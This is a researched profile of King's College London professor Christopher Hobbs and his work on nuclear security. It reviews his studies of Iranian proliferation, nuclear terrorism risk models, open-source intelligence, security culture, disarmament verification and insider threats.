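# Christopher Hobbs: a career in nuclear security research at King's College London

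## Who is Christopher Hobbs, and how did a physicist come to work on nuclear security?

Christopher Hobbs is Professor of Science and International Security in the Department of War Studies at King's College London, where he has worked since 2006. He studies how governments and companies keep nuclear and radioactive material away from people who would misuse it. Much of that research is about everyday work, such as how staff at a nuclear site treat its security rules, or what a customs officer does when a radiation alarm goes off. He has also written on Iran's nuclear programme and on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is drawn from publicly available information.

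His university profile, King's College London's *Professor Christopher Hobbs*, adds several related subjects: terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, supply chain security, and the insider threat, meaning the risk that someone with authorised access will misuse it. He teaches master's courses on most of these, including "Armchair Intelligence", on online investigation. He also directs a British government programme that helps other countries protect their nuclear facilities.

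### What nuclear security is

Nuclear security means preventing and detecting theft, sabotage, smuggling and other malicious acts involving nuclear or radioactive material and facilities. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting their harm. A cooling pump that fails because a bearing wore out is a safety problem, but an employee disabling the same pump on purpose is a security problem, even though the reactor may behave identically in both cases. Non-proliferation covers efforts to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading to more states or groups. A typical concern is that a government enriching uranium for civil purposes might one day use it to make bombs. Better guards would not prevent this, because they work for the government. The fields overlap when, for example, a thief sells enriched uranium to a terrorist group, which is a failure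 of both nuclear security and non-proliferation.

Many more countries have nuclear material or reactors to protect than have nuclear weapons. According to *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security*, a case study King's College London submitted to the 2021 national assessment of British research, nine states have more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them. More than 30 countries hold civil nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and over 50 operate power or research reactors that a saboteur might attack.

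Work on nuclear security needs some physics and some politics. Suppose a detector at a port sounds an alarm over a shipping container. Physics helps to determine whether the radiation comes from smuggled material or from ordinary cargo that is naturally radioactive. But whether the port has a detector, and whether the officer on shift has the time and authority to hold the container, depends on money, law and organisational habits. Researchers who ignore either side may design a detector that nobody uses properly or recommend a check that no instrument can perform.

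### His training

Hobbs took an MPhys (an undergraduate master's degree in physics) at Oxford, then a PhD in physics at the University of London. His King's profile does not give the years of these degrees or the subject of his thesis.

Hobbs may have published some of his doctoral work. Between 2004 and 2006, a "C. Hobbs" in the physics department at King's, a college of the University of London, published papers with the physicist Lev Kantorovich on how a single molecule behaves on a silicon surface. The name, university and dates fit, but Hobbs's institutional biographies do not mention these papers, so the identification is an inference and could be wrong.

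The molecule was C60, a hollow cage of sixty carbon atoms. Keeling, Humphry and colleagues (2005), in *Bond Breaking Coupled with Translation in Rolling of Covalently Bound Molecules*, pushed it along a trough in the silicon with the fine tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. The height of the tip rose and fell in a pattern that repeated only every three or four atomic spacings. A sliding molecule would have repeated the pattern at every spacing, so they concluded that it was rolling. According to quantum-mechanical calculations, four bonds hold the cage to the surface. When the tip pushes, the two at the back break, and the cage tips over the two in front, which act as a hinge, until two new bonds form. Martsinovich, Hobbs and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation of C60 on the Si(001) surface*, worked out further routes the molecule could take, and reported that only about one attempt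 in ten produced a regular pattern. If this was the same Hobbs, his doctoral field was the computation of chemical bonds, which has no direct bearing on reactors or bombs.

### Why a war studies department wanted scientists

King's set up its present Department of War Studies in 1962 around the military historian Michael Howard. *The Development of War Studies at King's College London*, by the historian Joseph Maiolo, recounts that Howard thought war too complicated for any single discipline. In principle, that left room for a physicist from the start, but the department never had more than a dozen staff through the 1980s and 1990s. When Maiolo arrived in September 2001, most of the staff were historians of the two world wars and the early Cold War. The department grew rapidly after the attacks of that month, and within about fifteen years it had some 50 permanent academics, most of them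 political scientists.

In 2003 the MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago charity, committed more than $50 million over six years to draw scientists and engineers into security policy. According to *MacArthur Launches $50 Million Science, Technology and Security Initiative* (2003), the foundation's president, Jonathan Fanton, reasoned that the scientists who had worked on the first nuclear weapons were retiring or dying, and that the number of independent specialists had dropped just as the threat of terrorism grew.

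The American academics interviewed for Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003) mostly blamed the lack of replacements on the way universities hire. Frank von Hippel of Princeton complained that physics departments did not regard the analysis of nuclear weapons policy as physics. Clifford Singer, at the University of Illinois, said that scientists who worked across disciplines had trouble getting tenure. At Cornell, Judith Reppy's peace studies programme had no doctoral student working on nuclear weapons. Money was also short because two other foundations had stopped funding international security work in the autumn of 2001.

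Most of the university grants went to the United States, but King's received $1.2 million over three years to help establish a science and security programme inside War Studies. That was more than half of what the foundation gave in that round to research and training institutions in Britain, Russia and China. The programme became the Centre for Science and Security Studies (CSSS), which the MacArthur Foundation's *King's College London, Department of War Studies* describes as "founded in 2003 with Foundation support". The foundation lists a grant of the same size under 2002, which is probably the same award.

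Between 2002 and 2020 the MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the department for work of this kind, worth about $7.5 million in total. The foundation's *King's College London, Centre for Science and Security Studies* lists three smaller grants to the centre itself. MacArthur was never the only source of funding, and by the mid-2010s, according to Maiolo, most of the centre's income came from research and training on weapons proliferation, disarmament and arms control.

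The centre also launched an MA in Science and Security in 2005, according to *King's College London*, a page of staff biographies from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a European network of research institutes. The course took five or six students a year, and MacArthur paid for it specifically to teach scientists security studies.

Hobbs was one of several people at the centre who came from the sciences. James Acton, also a physicist, lectured there until 2008, when he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, as ISODARCO's *James Acton* records. Robert Downes, who had a doctorate in mathematics, held a MacArthur fellowship in nuclear security at the centre, according to the World Economic Forum's *Robert J. Downes*. He later wrote with Hobbs about smuggling.

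Acton's path was closer to what the foundation came to expect. In 2007 it commissioned a review of the whole initiative, and the reviewers, in the MacArthur Foundation's *Science, Technology and Security (STS) Initiative*, estimated that it would reach 60 to 70 per cent of its target of 100 new specialists. They doubted that science departments would take in junior scholars in this field, and found that the initiative had in practice opened routes into security work outside universities. One reason they gave was that a technical PhD keeps its value as a credential far longer in policy circles than in academic research. Their evidence was mainly American, so it applies only loosely to London. Still, Hobbs seems to be an exception, a scientist who made a full academic career in security. He did so in a department of historians and political scientists, which roughly fits the reviewers' view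 that schools of public policy were more likely than science departments to offer permanent posts.

### The move, and the posts that followed

It is not known why Hobbs changed fields. His biographies at King's and at the consortium list his physics degrees and then his work on security, without giving a reason for the change. The timing suggests that he had an opportunity that a physicist in London with an interest in policy would not have had five years earlier. King's has employed him since February 2006, when the centre was about three years old and its master's course for scientists had just begun. In the same year, MacArthur awarded the department another $900,000 for interdisciplinary research and training to improve scientific advice on security policy.

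King's College London gives the month Hobbs started working there, but not the title or department of his first post. He may have joined the centre at once or worked elsewhere in the college first. His earliest posts with a recorded title are two research fellowships that started in 2010.

| Date | Post at King's College London |
|---|---|
| From February 2006 | Member of staff; first title unknown |
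| 2010–2012 | Research Fellow, with Leverhulme funding |
| 2012–2014 | Research Fellow, with MacArthur funding |
| By 2013 | Lecturer |
| By 2018 | Reader in Science and Security; Co-Director of CSSS |
| By 2021 | Professor of Science and International Security; still Co-Director of CSSS |
| By 2021, and still in April 2025 | Director of the King's Institute for Applied Security Studies (KIASS) |
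| By March 2026 | Professor; no longer Director of KIASS or Co-Director of CSSS |

"By" marks the earliest year in which a source shows him in the post, so he may have started earlier. In the British system, a Reader ranks just below a professor. The date for that post comes from The Portobello Bookshop's *Hassan Elbahtimy*, a bookseller's page on one of his co-authors, which appears to reproduce the author notes from their 2018 book.

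The biography at the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium places both fellowships before his lectureship, but the second fellowship ran until 2014 and he was already a Lecturer by 2013. The second fellowship and the lectureship most likely overlapped, with the MacArthur Foundation paying for his research time for a while after the appointment. The money probably came from a $1.65 million grant that MacArthur made to the department in 2011 to train a new generation of nuclear security experts, though no source explicitly links his fellowship to that grant.

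The fellowships gave him about four years of outside research funding, and his first book, on how Iran's neighbours might respond to an Iranian bomb, came out in that period. Wyn Bowen, a specialist in weapons proliferation, directed the centre from September 2007 until 2014. Hobbs later ran it jointly with Matthew Moran, his most frequent co-author, who came to King's in 2011 and has a doctorate from University College London. Hobbs then directed KIASS, an institute that teaches and works with people already employed in defence and security.

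CSSS, the centre that gave Hobbs his start, may no longer exist in its old form. King's has opened a Centre for Nuclear Strategy and Security in the same department. *Euro-Atlantic deterrence*, the notice of its launch event, gives the new centre's subject as nuclear weapons and international security, which is part of what CSSS used to cover. The description does not include terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, which CSSS also studied, or the protection of civil nuclear sites, on which Hobbs has spent most of his career. It is unclear whether the new centre replaced CSSS.

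Hobbs went on sabbatical, and King's College London says he cannot take on more doctoral students until September 2026. His profile lists no new post after the sabbatical.

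## What did he and his co-authors argue about Iran, nuclear terrorism and open-source intelligence?

Hobbs worked on Iran and open-source intelligence mainly with Matthew Moran, who is now Professor of International Security and head of the Department of War Studies. Moran studies why states seek weapons of mass destruction and, separately, riots and public disorder. His current subject is the use of chemical weapons in Syria (King's College London, *Matthew Moran*). Early in his career he was a research associate at another King's group, the International Centre for Security Analysis (openDemocracy, *Matthew Moran*). He and Hobbs wrote an article and a short book on Iran, edited a volume on open-source intelligence, and later wrote a book on disarmament with two colleagues.

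Daniel Salisbury, the third editor of the open-source volume, studies the illicit trade in weapons technology, including North Korea's use of diplomats to evade sanctions. He took all three of his degrees at King's. His first was in war studies, but he later took the MA in Science and Security, which the centre had set up for scientists. He was a Senior Research Fellow at CSSS until April 2023, according to King's College London's *Dr Daniel Salisbury*, and also worked with Hobbs on a study of ports.

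### Would an Iranian bomb set off a chain?

In a proliferation cascade, one state acquires nuclear weapons and its neighbours acquire them in response. In the early 2010s many politicians expected a cascade in the Middle East if Iran built a bomb. RUSI's *Is a Nuclear Iran as Dangerous As We Think* recounts that William Hague, then British Foreign Secretary, warned of "the most serious round of nuclear proliferation since nuclear weapons were invented". The forecast also served as an argument for war. If an Iranian bomb would lead to Saudi, Egyptian and Turkish bombs, attacking Iran's facilities first could look like the lesser danger, even though most analysts accepted that an attack would only delay the programme.

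In *Looking Beyond a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, Moran and Hobbs (2012) examined what drives the main regional powers and concluded that a cascade of proliferation would not necessarily follow. In *Exploring Regional Responses to a Nuclear Iran*, Hobbs and Moran (2013) called a domino effect highly unlikely. The book's claim is a forecast, and it is harder to defend than the article's, which would be true even if a cascade were quite probable, as long as it was not inevitable.

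Hobbs and Moran began with what a nuclear-armed Iran would look like, because its neighbours' response would depend on it. Iran might test a weapon openly, or build one in secret and admit nothing, as most observers think Israel has done since the late 1960s. Secrecy could spare Iran further sanctions or a military attack, but Iran would have to hide the movement of uranium from its mines, the uranium's conversion, and the supply of material to the centrifuges that enrich it. Foreign governments had discovered the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow before either began operating, so Hobbs and Moran thought it highly unlikely that any further sites would stay secret.

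They then set out three reasons why people expected Iran's neighbours to seek nuclear weapons too. A state that fears a nuclear Iran may want its own deterrent. Rivals might also want a bomb for prestige, if Iran's raised its standing and made them look second-rate. Finally, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 that don't have nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and if Iran broke that promise and kept its bomb, other members might feel less bound by theirs.

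Hobbs and Moran then examined in four chapters whether these pressures would be enough. They identified a "logic of restraint" in Saudi Arabia and found a consistent nuclear policy in Egypt despite political upheaval. They linked Turkey's restraint to its integration into international institutions. Syria's regime was in flux, two years into a civil war.

Two months after the book, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published a study with a similar conclusion and more direct evidence. *An Uncertain Future* (Joshi and Stephens, 2013) drew on more than forty interviews with politicians, diplomats and military officers in eight countries. Joshi and Stephens judged Saudi Arabia unlikely to seek a bomb even if Iran got one. They thought Egypt felt the threat less urgently than other American allies and would mainly want its existing partnerships reaffirmed.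 They expected Turkey to rely on NATO, and thought it might draw more attention to the American nuclear weapons already on its soil. A separate report on Saudi Arabia, excerpted in USIP's *Iran Nuke May Not Trigger Arms Race*, likewise predicted that the kingdom would strengthen its conventional forces and rely on the United States.

Most of these forecasts assume that American protection would take the place of a bomb, so they depend on that protection being reliable. Some who expected a Saudi bomb already doubted that it was. *What's Behind Saudi Arabia's Nuclear Anxiety* (CERI Strategy Papers, 2012) lists the evidence they cited: uncertain American guarantees, close ties with Pakistan, the pursuit of prestige, and repeated statements by Saudi officials. Kuperman (2014) thought regional proliferation might be inevitable even after a diplomatic agreement, because any deal Iran would accept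 would leave it several routes to a weapon. Esfandiary and Tabatabai (2015), in *Why Nuclear Dominoes Won't Fall in the Middle East*, disagreed about the effect of a deal, pointing to the technical, diplomatic and political obstacles that each neighbour would face. Many of those obstacles would remain if Iran had a bomb, though the neighbours would have a stronger reason to overcome them.

The Saudi statements have since become more explicit. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that his country would match an Iranian bomb as soon as possible, and he repeated the pledge to Fox News in 2023. Joshi and Stephens had explained that such pledges are hard to interpret because states have every incentive to exaggerate their likely response, either to deter Iran or to win outside support. Still, the crown prince would probably make the decision himself, and a public promise is awkward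 to break. His statements make the judgement "highly unlikely" harder to defend for Saudi Arabia than for the other three countries.

Hobbs and Moran gave a separate chapter to the fear that Iran would pass nuclear material, technology or a finished weapon to terrorists. A more common worry is that a bomb would make Iran bolder in backing armed groups with conventional weapons. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich took this view in Senate testimony (Krepinevich, 2015). Borghard and Rapp-Hooper objected that most such analysis fails to explain how Iran would use the bomb to bring this about. Iran could also shield its allies without giving up control of a weapon, so evidence for one fear is not evidence for the other.

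The book closes with measures other governments could take to make a cascade less likely. Joshi and Stephens proposed that the United States show that its existing guarantees were credible and clarify when it would act on them. They found some Saudi and Emirati interest in hosting American nuclear weapons, but thought such a deployment unlikely and undesirable.

Events have not tested Hobbs and Moran's forecast, which was about what the four neighbours would do once Iran had a bomb. Iran was what specialists call a threshold state, able to produce a bomb fairly quickly once it decided to, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) points out that its programme was vulnerable because it had not yet built one. Israel attacked the programme in June 2025, and in February 2026 Israel and the United States went to war with Iran. None of the four neighbours built a bomb while Iran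 was only close to having one, which is mild evidence for restraint. Kuperman's forecast is no easier to check, because he made an exception for a programme stopped by military action.

The war bears on some of the reasoning. According to Kritik Bakis' *Can Saudi Arabia Keep Hedging*, Saudi Arabia held back from joining the war through six weeks of fighting, even as Iran retaliated against infrastructure in the Gulf states. But that was restraint about a conventional war, and American protection did not prevent the attacks, which may leave Saudi leaders less willing to depend on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also come under strain without an Iranian bomb. In a commentary published by the European Leadership Network (2026), Tarja Cronberg considers whether the treaty will survive the use of force against suspected proliferators.

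### Can anyone estimate the chance of nuclear terrorism?

*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) starts from published estimates of the annual chance of a nuclear terrorist attack. Hobbs wrote it with Robert Downes, a mathematician who held a fellowship at the centre. By their reading, the estimates ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. The low figure came from John Mueller, who thinks the threat is exaggerated, and the high one from Graham Allison of Harvard.

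They traced the gap to a lack of data. Insurers can charge young men more for car insurance because they have records of thousands of past crashes. For a rare event, analysts have to use judgement instead, guided by similar events whose frequency is known. They have very little to guide them on nuclear terrorism. Nobody has carried out a large-scale attack, only a handful of malicious thefts are public, and the IAEA's database of incidents depends on voluntary reports. Downes and Hobbs called nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", John Adams's term for a danger about which nobody has enough information to give a meaningful probability. Their other example was an invasion by hostile aliens. Experts can still produce numbers for such a risk, but the numbers measure how strongly the experts believe something.

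Many of the models are event trees. The analyst divides an attack into steps, such as stealing the material, getting it out of the building, making a device and setting it off. Each step gets a probability of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, and the analyst multiplies them:

P(attack succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Moderate disagreements about how likely each step of an attack is to succeed can lead to enormous disagreements about the attack's overall chance. An attack with twenty steps has about a 12 per cent chance of succeeding if each step has a nine in ten chance. The overall chance falls to about one in a million if each step has a one in two chance, and to about one in 3.5 billion if each has a one in three chance.

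Matthew Bunn, whose 2006 model is among the best known, put the chance of an attack at 29 per cent over a decade. His inputs included a 30 per cent annual chance that a group would try to buy nuclear material on the black market and a 20 per cent chance that it would succeed. He based these figures on al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which had succeeded, and he acknowledged that this evidence was thin.

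More data would not fully solve the problem, because terrorists adapt to each new defence, and that changes the probability being estimated. Engineers developed event trees for systems such as nuclear reactors, where installing a backup does not change how often a valve fails. But a smuggler who learns that a port has radiation detectors may well use another port. Downes and Hobbs cited research finding that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but led terrorists to turn to hostage-taking and assassination, with a similar loss of civilian lives.

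They also found the model circular. An analyst has to know a group's wider strategy to say how likely it is to try the black market, but the analyst is using the model to work out that strategy. The US National Research Council had made the same criticism of event trees for bioterrorism. A fixed sequence of steps by a generic group also ignores large differences between real groups. Aum Shinrikyo operated mostly in a rich country with working police and intelligence services, while al-Qaeda at times had direct support from a state.

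Downes and Hobbs still thought models were useful for organising an argument. Bunn's tree, for instance, identifies the security of nuclear material as the point where policy can do most. If several experts fill in the same tree, they can see where they disagree. Two might disagree only about whether a group could make a working device from stolen uranium, and researchers could then study that question. Downes and Hobbs also suggested building separate models for different steps, and using models in which the probabilities change with government policy.

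In *Nuclear terrorism*, a shorter piece for a wider audience, Downes and Hobbs (2017) advised decision-makers to avoid numerical likelihoods in their deliberations. This advice seems to go further than their argument supports. Governments have spent tens of billions of dollars on nuclear security since the early 1990s, and any such budget implies some view of how likely an attack is, which is harder to criticise if the number is left unstated. The point about adaptation counts against using one fixed probability, but the policy-dependent models they recommend also contain probabilities.

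The historical record provides some evidence. If the annual chance of an attack had been one in two, as they interpret Allison, the probability of no attack in the twelve years from 2005 to 2016 would have been about one in 4,000. At an annual chance of one in a hundred, that probability would have been nearly 90 per cent, and at one in three billion, almost 100 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the highest estimates, but it cannot show whether the risk is serious or negligible, which is what a government most needs to know.

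Other specialists accept much of this but have been more tolerant of estimates. Political Violence at a Glance's *How Likely Is Nuclear Terrorism* (2012) calls the step-by-step method "not ridiculous on its face", but adds that there are no data for comparing Allison's model with Mueller's. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) still devotes a chapter to the use of risk assessment for both threats.

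### What can outsiders learn from public sources?

Some of the evidence about secret nuclear programmes, such as Iran's, is public. *Open Source Intelligence in the Twenty-First Century* (Hobbs, Moran and Salisbury, 2014) collects work on how researchers use public information to study nuclear proliferation, humanitarian crises and terrorism. One chapter opens with Sohaib Athar, a man in Abbottabad who tweeted in May 2011 about a helicopter overhead that turned out to be part of the secret American raid on Osama bin Laden's house. The editors' own example is the chemical attacks in Syria, where major powers based their intelligence assessments partly on videos, social media and press reports.

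Public information, such as a photograph of a destroyed tank on social media, becomes open-source intelligence (OSINT) only when someone has checked where it came from, worked out what it means and passed it to a person who needs to know.

Hobbs and Moran wrote the volume's chapter on nuclear programmes, *Armchair Safeguards*. Safeguards are the checks by which the IAEA verifies that states are not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons, and the title suggests making similar checks from a desk, without an inspector's access. An analyst would find it hard to establish whether a state has sought nuclear weapons, is seeking them now or is likely to in future. Weapons programmes are secret and divided so that few people see the whole. Political statements about nuclear intentions are difficult to verify. Much of the technology also has civil uses, which can give a weapons programme a credible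 cover story for a time.

India, whose history they drew on, illustrates the last two difficulties. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the Indian government described the explosion as peaceful too. An outsider could have known about the reactor for years without being able to tell what the government would do with the plutonium.

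Public sources are better at revealing activity than intention. An outsider can look for the things Iran would have had to hide, such as uranium leaving a mine. The Stanley Center (2022) noted that public analysts now follow North Korea's nuclear programme and China's growing missile forces. The IAEA does this work too. Five years before the King's volume appeared, *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) described open sources as increasingly important to safeguards. More recently, Fischer, in *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, recommended OSINT as a complement to inspections because the agency "cannot monitor everything" and more countries are building nuclear plants.

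Public reports can also mislead. According to SPYSCAPE's *Nuclear Sleuths*, journalists speculated in 2001 that Saddam Hussein might already have tested a nuclear weapon, but no evidence of a test has ever emerged. The article also quotes the intelligence scholar Amy Zegart's warning that governments or troublemakers will use cheap satellite imagery and deepfakes to spread convincing falsehoods.

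Hobbs and colleagues wrote in 2014 of a "revolution" in public information, and concluded that there were now "relatively few areas that open source research cannot penetrate". Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi are more sceptical of such language in *The rise of open-source intelligence* (2025). They reviewed the scholarly literature, discussed their findings with 15 security experts, and concluded that OSINT evolved from older intelligence practices, with precedents as far back as Renaissance Venice. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2014 editors were describing how people create and share information, and Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi accept that the amount of it has exploded. But they deny that this has democratised intelligence, because most people lack the expertise and coordination needed to turn the material into something reliable.

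Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi identify the main difficulties as too much information, doubtful reliability, and legal and ethical limits. Hobbs and Moran addressed the first in a 2018 paper on combining algorithms with human analysts. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi also describe a case that supports the 2014 editors' optimism, in which Bellingcat, a group of civilian investigators, identified Russian military intelligence officers involved in the 2018 poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury. The officers' identities were a fact that investigators could find, but a government that keeps its nuclear options open may not have decided whether to build a bomb. In that case, even a complete set of documents would not show whether it will.

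## What has he found about the people who guard nuclear material, and what has he led?

Much of Hobbs's work since the mid-2010s concerns the staff of nuclear facilities and the inspectors who may one day visit them. He studies why security fails at sites with good fences, alarms and instructions.

### Security culture at British nuclear sites

Hobbs and Moran begin *Exploring the human dimension of nuclear security* (2022) with real incidents. In 1979 a temporary worker stole low-enriched uranium from a fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, and tried to extort money from its owner. In 1982 a man working at South Africa's Koeberg power station planted bombs there for the African National Congress before the station started up. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and reached the building that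 stores its highly enriched uranium. A security camera was out of order, and the guards had grown used to false alarms. Alvira (2022), in *Re-emphasizing the Human Factor in Nuclear Security*, concludes that someone with even a basic knowledge of a site's weak points can get past protection that staff do not use carefully.

Security culture means the shared beliefs and habits that shape how seriously an organisation's staff take security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a guide to it in 2008. States do not have to follow the guide, and there was little research on how sites put such advice into practice.

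The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's old nuclear sites, paid Hobbs and Moran to find out. Between July 2017 and April 2018 they interviewed 43 people in organisations that the authority managed. The sites included power stations, stores of low-level waste, and facilities holding material that needs the strongest protection. The interviewees included finance officers, personnel managers and contractors as well as security staff.

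Hobbs and Moran drew on the work of Edgar Schein, a management scholar who divided organisational culture into what an outsider can see, the values members state, and the assumptions they no longer notice. A site might have a policy requiring staff to report suspicious behaviour, and posters reminding them to, while most of them assume that reporting a colleague is disloyal. An inspector would see the policy and the posters, but would probably learn about the assumption only by talking to people at length.

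Hobbs and Moran found a long-standing habit of secrecy about security. Secrecy keeps useful information from attackers, but staff who never hear about incidents have little reason to think one could happen at their own site. They recommended sharing more information about past incidents.

The interviews also showed, according to Alvira, that technical, operational and managerial staff had a far more abstract idea of the threat than security staff did, especially of the threat from insiders. Yet a thief's ordinary colleagues are the people most likely to notice a change in behaviour. Checks at the time of hiring cannot replace this vigilance, because most insider thefts happened more than five years after the thief started the job, according to an American regulatory study that Hobbs and Moran cited.

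Some leadership practices also unintentionally caused security problems. Hobbs and Moran advised managers to give up rigid, top-down methods and ask employees at every level for ideas. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, also recommends that operators include diverse voices when they design and test security. Kennedy, in *Managing insider risk 'entities' as the route to security convergence*, cites research suggesting that this helps because staff may look for ways round rules that managers wrote without consulting them.

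The 43 interviews can show that these problems exist, but not how common they are. The authority's head of security helped to arrange the interviews, which may have made some staff less candid. The findings also varied between organisations, and some interviewees said that their security teams were becoming easier to approach. Still, Kennedy's interviews with 14 security practitioners from the public and private sectors also found that organisations poorly understood insider risk, so at least part of the result probably holds outside these sites.

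King's College London dated the article 2020 in its submission to the 2021 national research assessment, but the journal published it online on 9 June 2022, in a volume dated 2021. The article was probably still awaiting publication when King's listed it. The authority had received a restricted report of the first findings in April 2018 and sent it to the 14 licensed companies and subsidiaries in its group. They had the findings about four years before most researchers outside the project could examine them.

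In *Nuclear Security Culture*, Hobbs, Salisbury and colleagues (2021) later looked for examples of success among programmes that the nuclear industry had launched over the previous ten years, mainly in Britain. They concluded that the successful programmes had support from senior management, built on existing safety culture, gave different occupational groups different training, and measured progress regularly. This is useful advice, but a study of successful programmes cannot establish that these features caused the success, since programmes that failed may have had them too.

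### Trust between inspectors and hosts

Hobbs has also studied how people's judgements could affect nuclear disarmament. If a state agreed to dismantle its warheads, foreign inspectors would want evidence that the objects they were shown were real warheads and that nobody was diverting the plutonium. But the host could not let them look closely, because warhead designs are secret and revealing one to a state without nuclear weapons would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

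One partial solution is an information barrier, which measures an object but shows the inspectors only whether it passes. Britain and Norway have been developing one since 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that it checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, is above an agreed threshold. The inspectors never see the ratio, so they have to decide how far to trust the result.

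A 2010 exercise, held before King's joined the project, showed how hard such decisions can be. British staff at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and maintains Britain's warheads, played hosts from an invented nuclear state called Torland. Norwegian inspectors represented Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. The hosts withheld the building's plans and described its purpose ambiguously. Although the hosts were honest, the inspectors left without a full picture of the site, could not work out where someone might divert material, and had little basis for confidence.

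King's helped design a further series of exercises, which began in 2013 with student participants. By April 2015 the organisers had held six, with people from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) describes them as tightly controlled simulations, each aimed at specific parts of the dismantlement process. The King's researchers, including Hobbs, collected qualitative data on how the two sides dealt with each other. King's says this research ran from 2014 to 2017 at a working nuclear facility in Norway, while *Trust and the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Elbahtimy, Bowen and Moran, 2017) calls it a two-year project.

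The researchers concluded that relations between inspectors and hosts could influence the outcome of technical assessments. In *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2018), Bowen, Elbahtimy, Hobbs and Moran argued that verification can never be complete, so inspectors must fill the gap with judgement. Their view of the host's intentions can affect how they read the evidence. For example, if a seal on a container looks slightly out of place, inspectors who like their hosts may put it down to rough handling, while those who feel obstructed may suspect cheating. The King's researchers also concluded that either side could manage or manipulate the relationship, so a dishonest host might benefit from being charming.

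The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* also supports the general point. It describes an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which events easily disrupted the participants' confidence. Steven Brunts, who reviewed the book for H-Net in 2020, thought the simulations gave substantial insight and supported its conclusions.

The study's participants were students. Professional inspectors would have more training and would answer to governments, and their hosts would have real secrets to protect. Training might make inspectors rely less on personal impressions, but hostility between their governments could make them rely on these more. The study is good evidence that relationships can affect verification, but weaker evidence of how much they would affect a real inspection.

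The remedy is also open to disagreement. Norway and the United Kingdom found that a cooperative host helped, but concluded from the 2010 exercise that only agreed, unambiguous procedures could reduce the risk of either side changing its behaviour. If the King's researchers are right, these procedures will help but won't remove the problem, because inspectors will still have to interpret whatever they do not settle.

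### The insider threat

Insiders are difficult to guard against because they often know how a site's security works. In August 2015, Hobbs and Moran published *Insider Threats*, an educational handbook of nuclear and non-nuclear cases. Few nuclear thefts are public, so teachers who want students to compare cases also need examples from other industries.

Hobbs co-wrote a companion volume, *Security Culture* (Chapman, Downes and colleagues, 2017), with seven others. It draws on subjects as different as Y-12 and the Hatton Garden Safe Deposit company, whose London vault burglars broke into over the Easter weekend of 2015. The alarm went off, but a guard who came to check saw nothing wrong from outside and left. A nuclear site could fail in the same way if its guards expected every alarm to be false.

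Cases like these show how security can fail, but they are a poor guide to which measures work. The authors chose them because something had gone wrong, and other sites with the same weaknesses may never have had an incident.

*Systematic analysis of security advice on the topic of insider threats* (Stewart and Hobbs, 2025) examines the guidance that organisations receive. Kennedy cites the review for the conclusion that existing methods of managing insider risk are limited and lack transparency. Kennedy also reports Martin and Mercer's finding that personnel security often has little evidence behind it.

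An Andrew Stewart, probably the same person, had already worked with such guidance. In 2024 he and Mark Handy published an insider threat maturity model, a scale for judging how developed an organisation's defences are, in Counter-Insider Threat Research and Practice. They built it by combining recommendations from several best practice documents and applied it at a large multinational investment bank. Combining documents can make the list of measures more complete, but if the originals have little evidence behind them, so will the combined list.

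The review's conclusion is awkward for anyone who teaches insider security, including Hobbs. The IAEA checked that the materials for his British training workshop agreed with international guidance. If the review's criticism also applies to nuclear guidance, that check could not show that the advice worked.

### The programmes and the handbook

Hobbs led Britain's Nuclear Security Culture Programme from 2014 to 2022. The government paid for it, and King's ran it with the security consultancy Amport Risk and a nuclear transport company. The programme offered training courses and workshops, supported new university courses, and helped organisations assess their own security culture. As part of the programme, King's also produced a handbook on nuclear security in universities and research institutes, based on interviews at six organisations.

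In *The United Kingdom's Experience in Developing and Delivering Physical Protection Workshops*, Hobbs describes a workshop on physical protection, meaning barriers, alarms and guards. Britain first developed it to accompany security upgrades in Russia and later opened it to other countries. Over six days, about a dozen specialists taught at most 16 participants, most of whom were directly responsible for nuclear security. The participants worked through an exercise set at an imaginary facility, voted anonymously by electronic handset so that the teachers could spot misunderstandings, and visited the Dungeness B power station. Hobbs listed long-term impact as one of the challenges, and his team tried to address it with follow-up work in the participants' own countries under the culture programme.

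King's College London's *King's at the 2020 International Conference on Nuclear Security (ICONS)* (2020) describes a less conventional teaching aid, a pack of playing cards developed separately from the programme, with 52 questions based on past incidents and good practice. The cards were meant to get staff talking about security, which the interviews at British sites suggested they seldom did freely.

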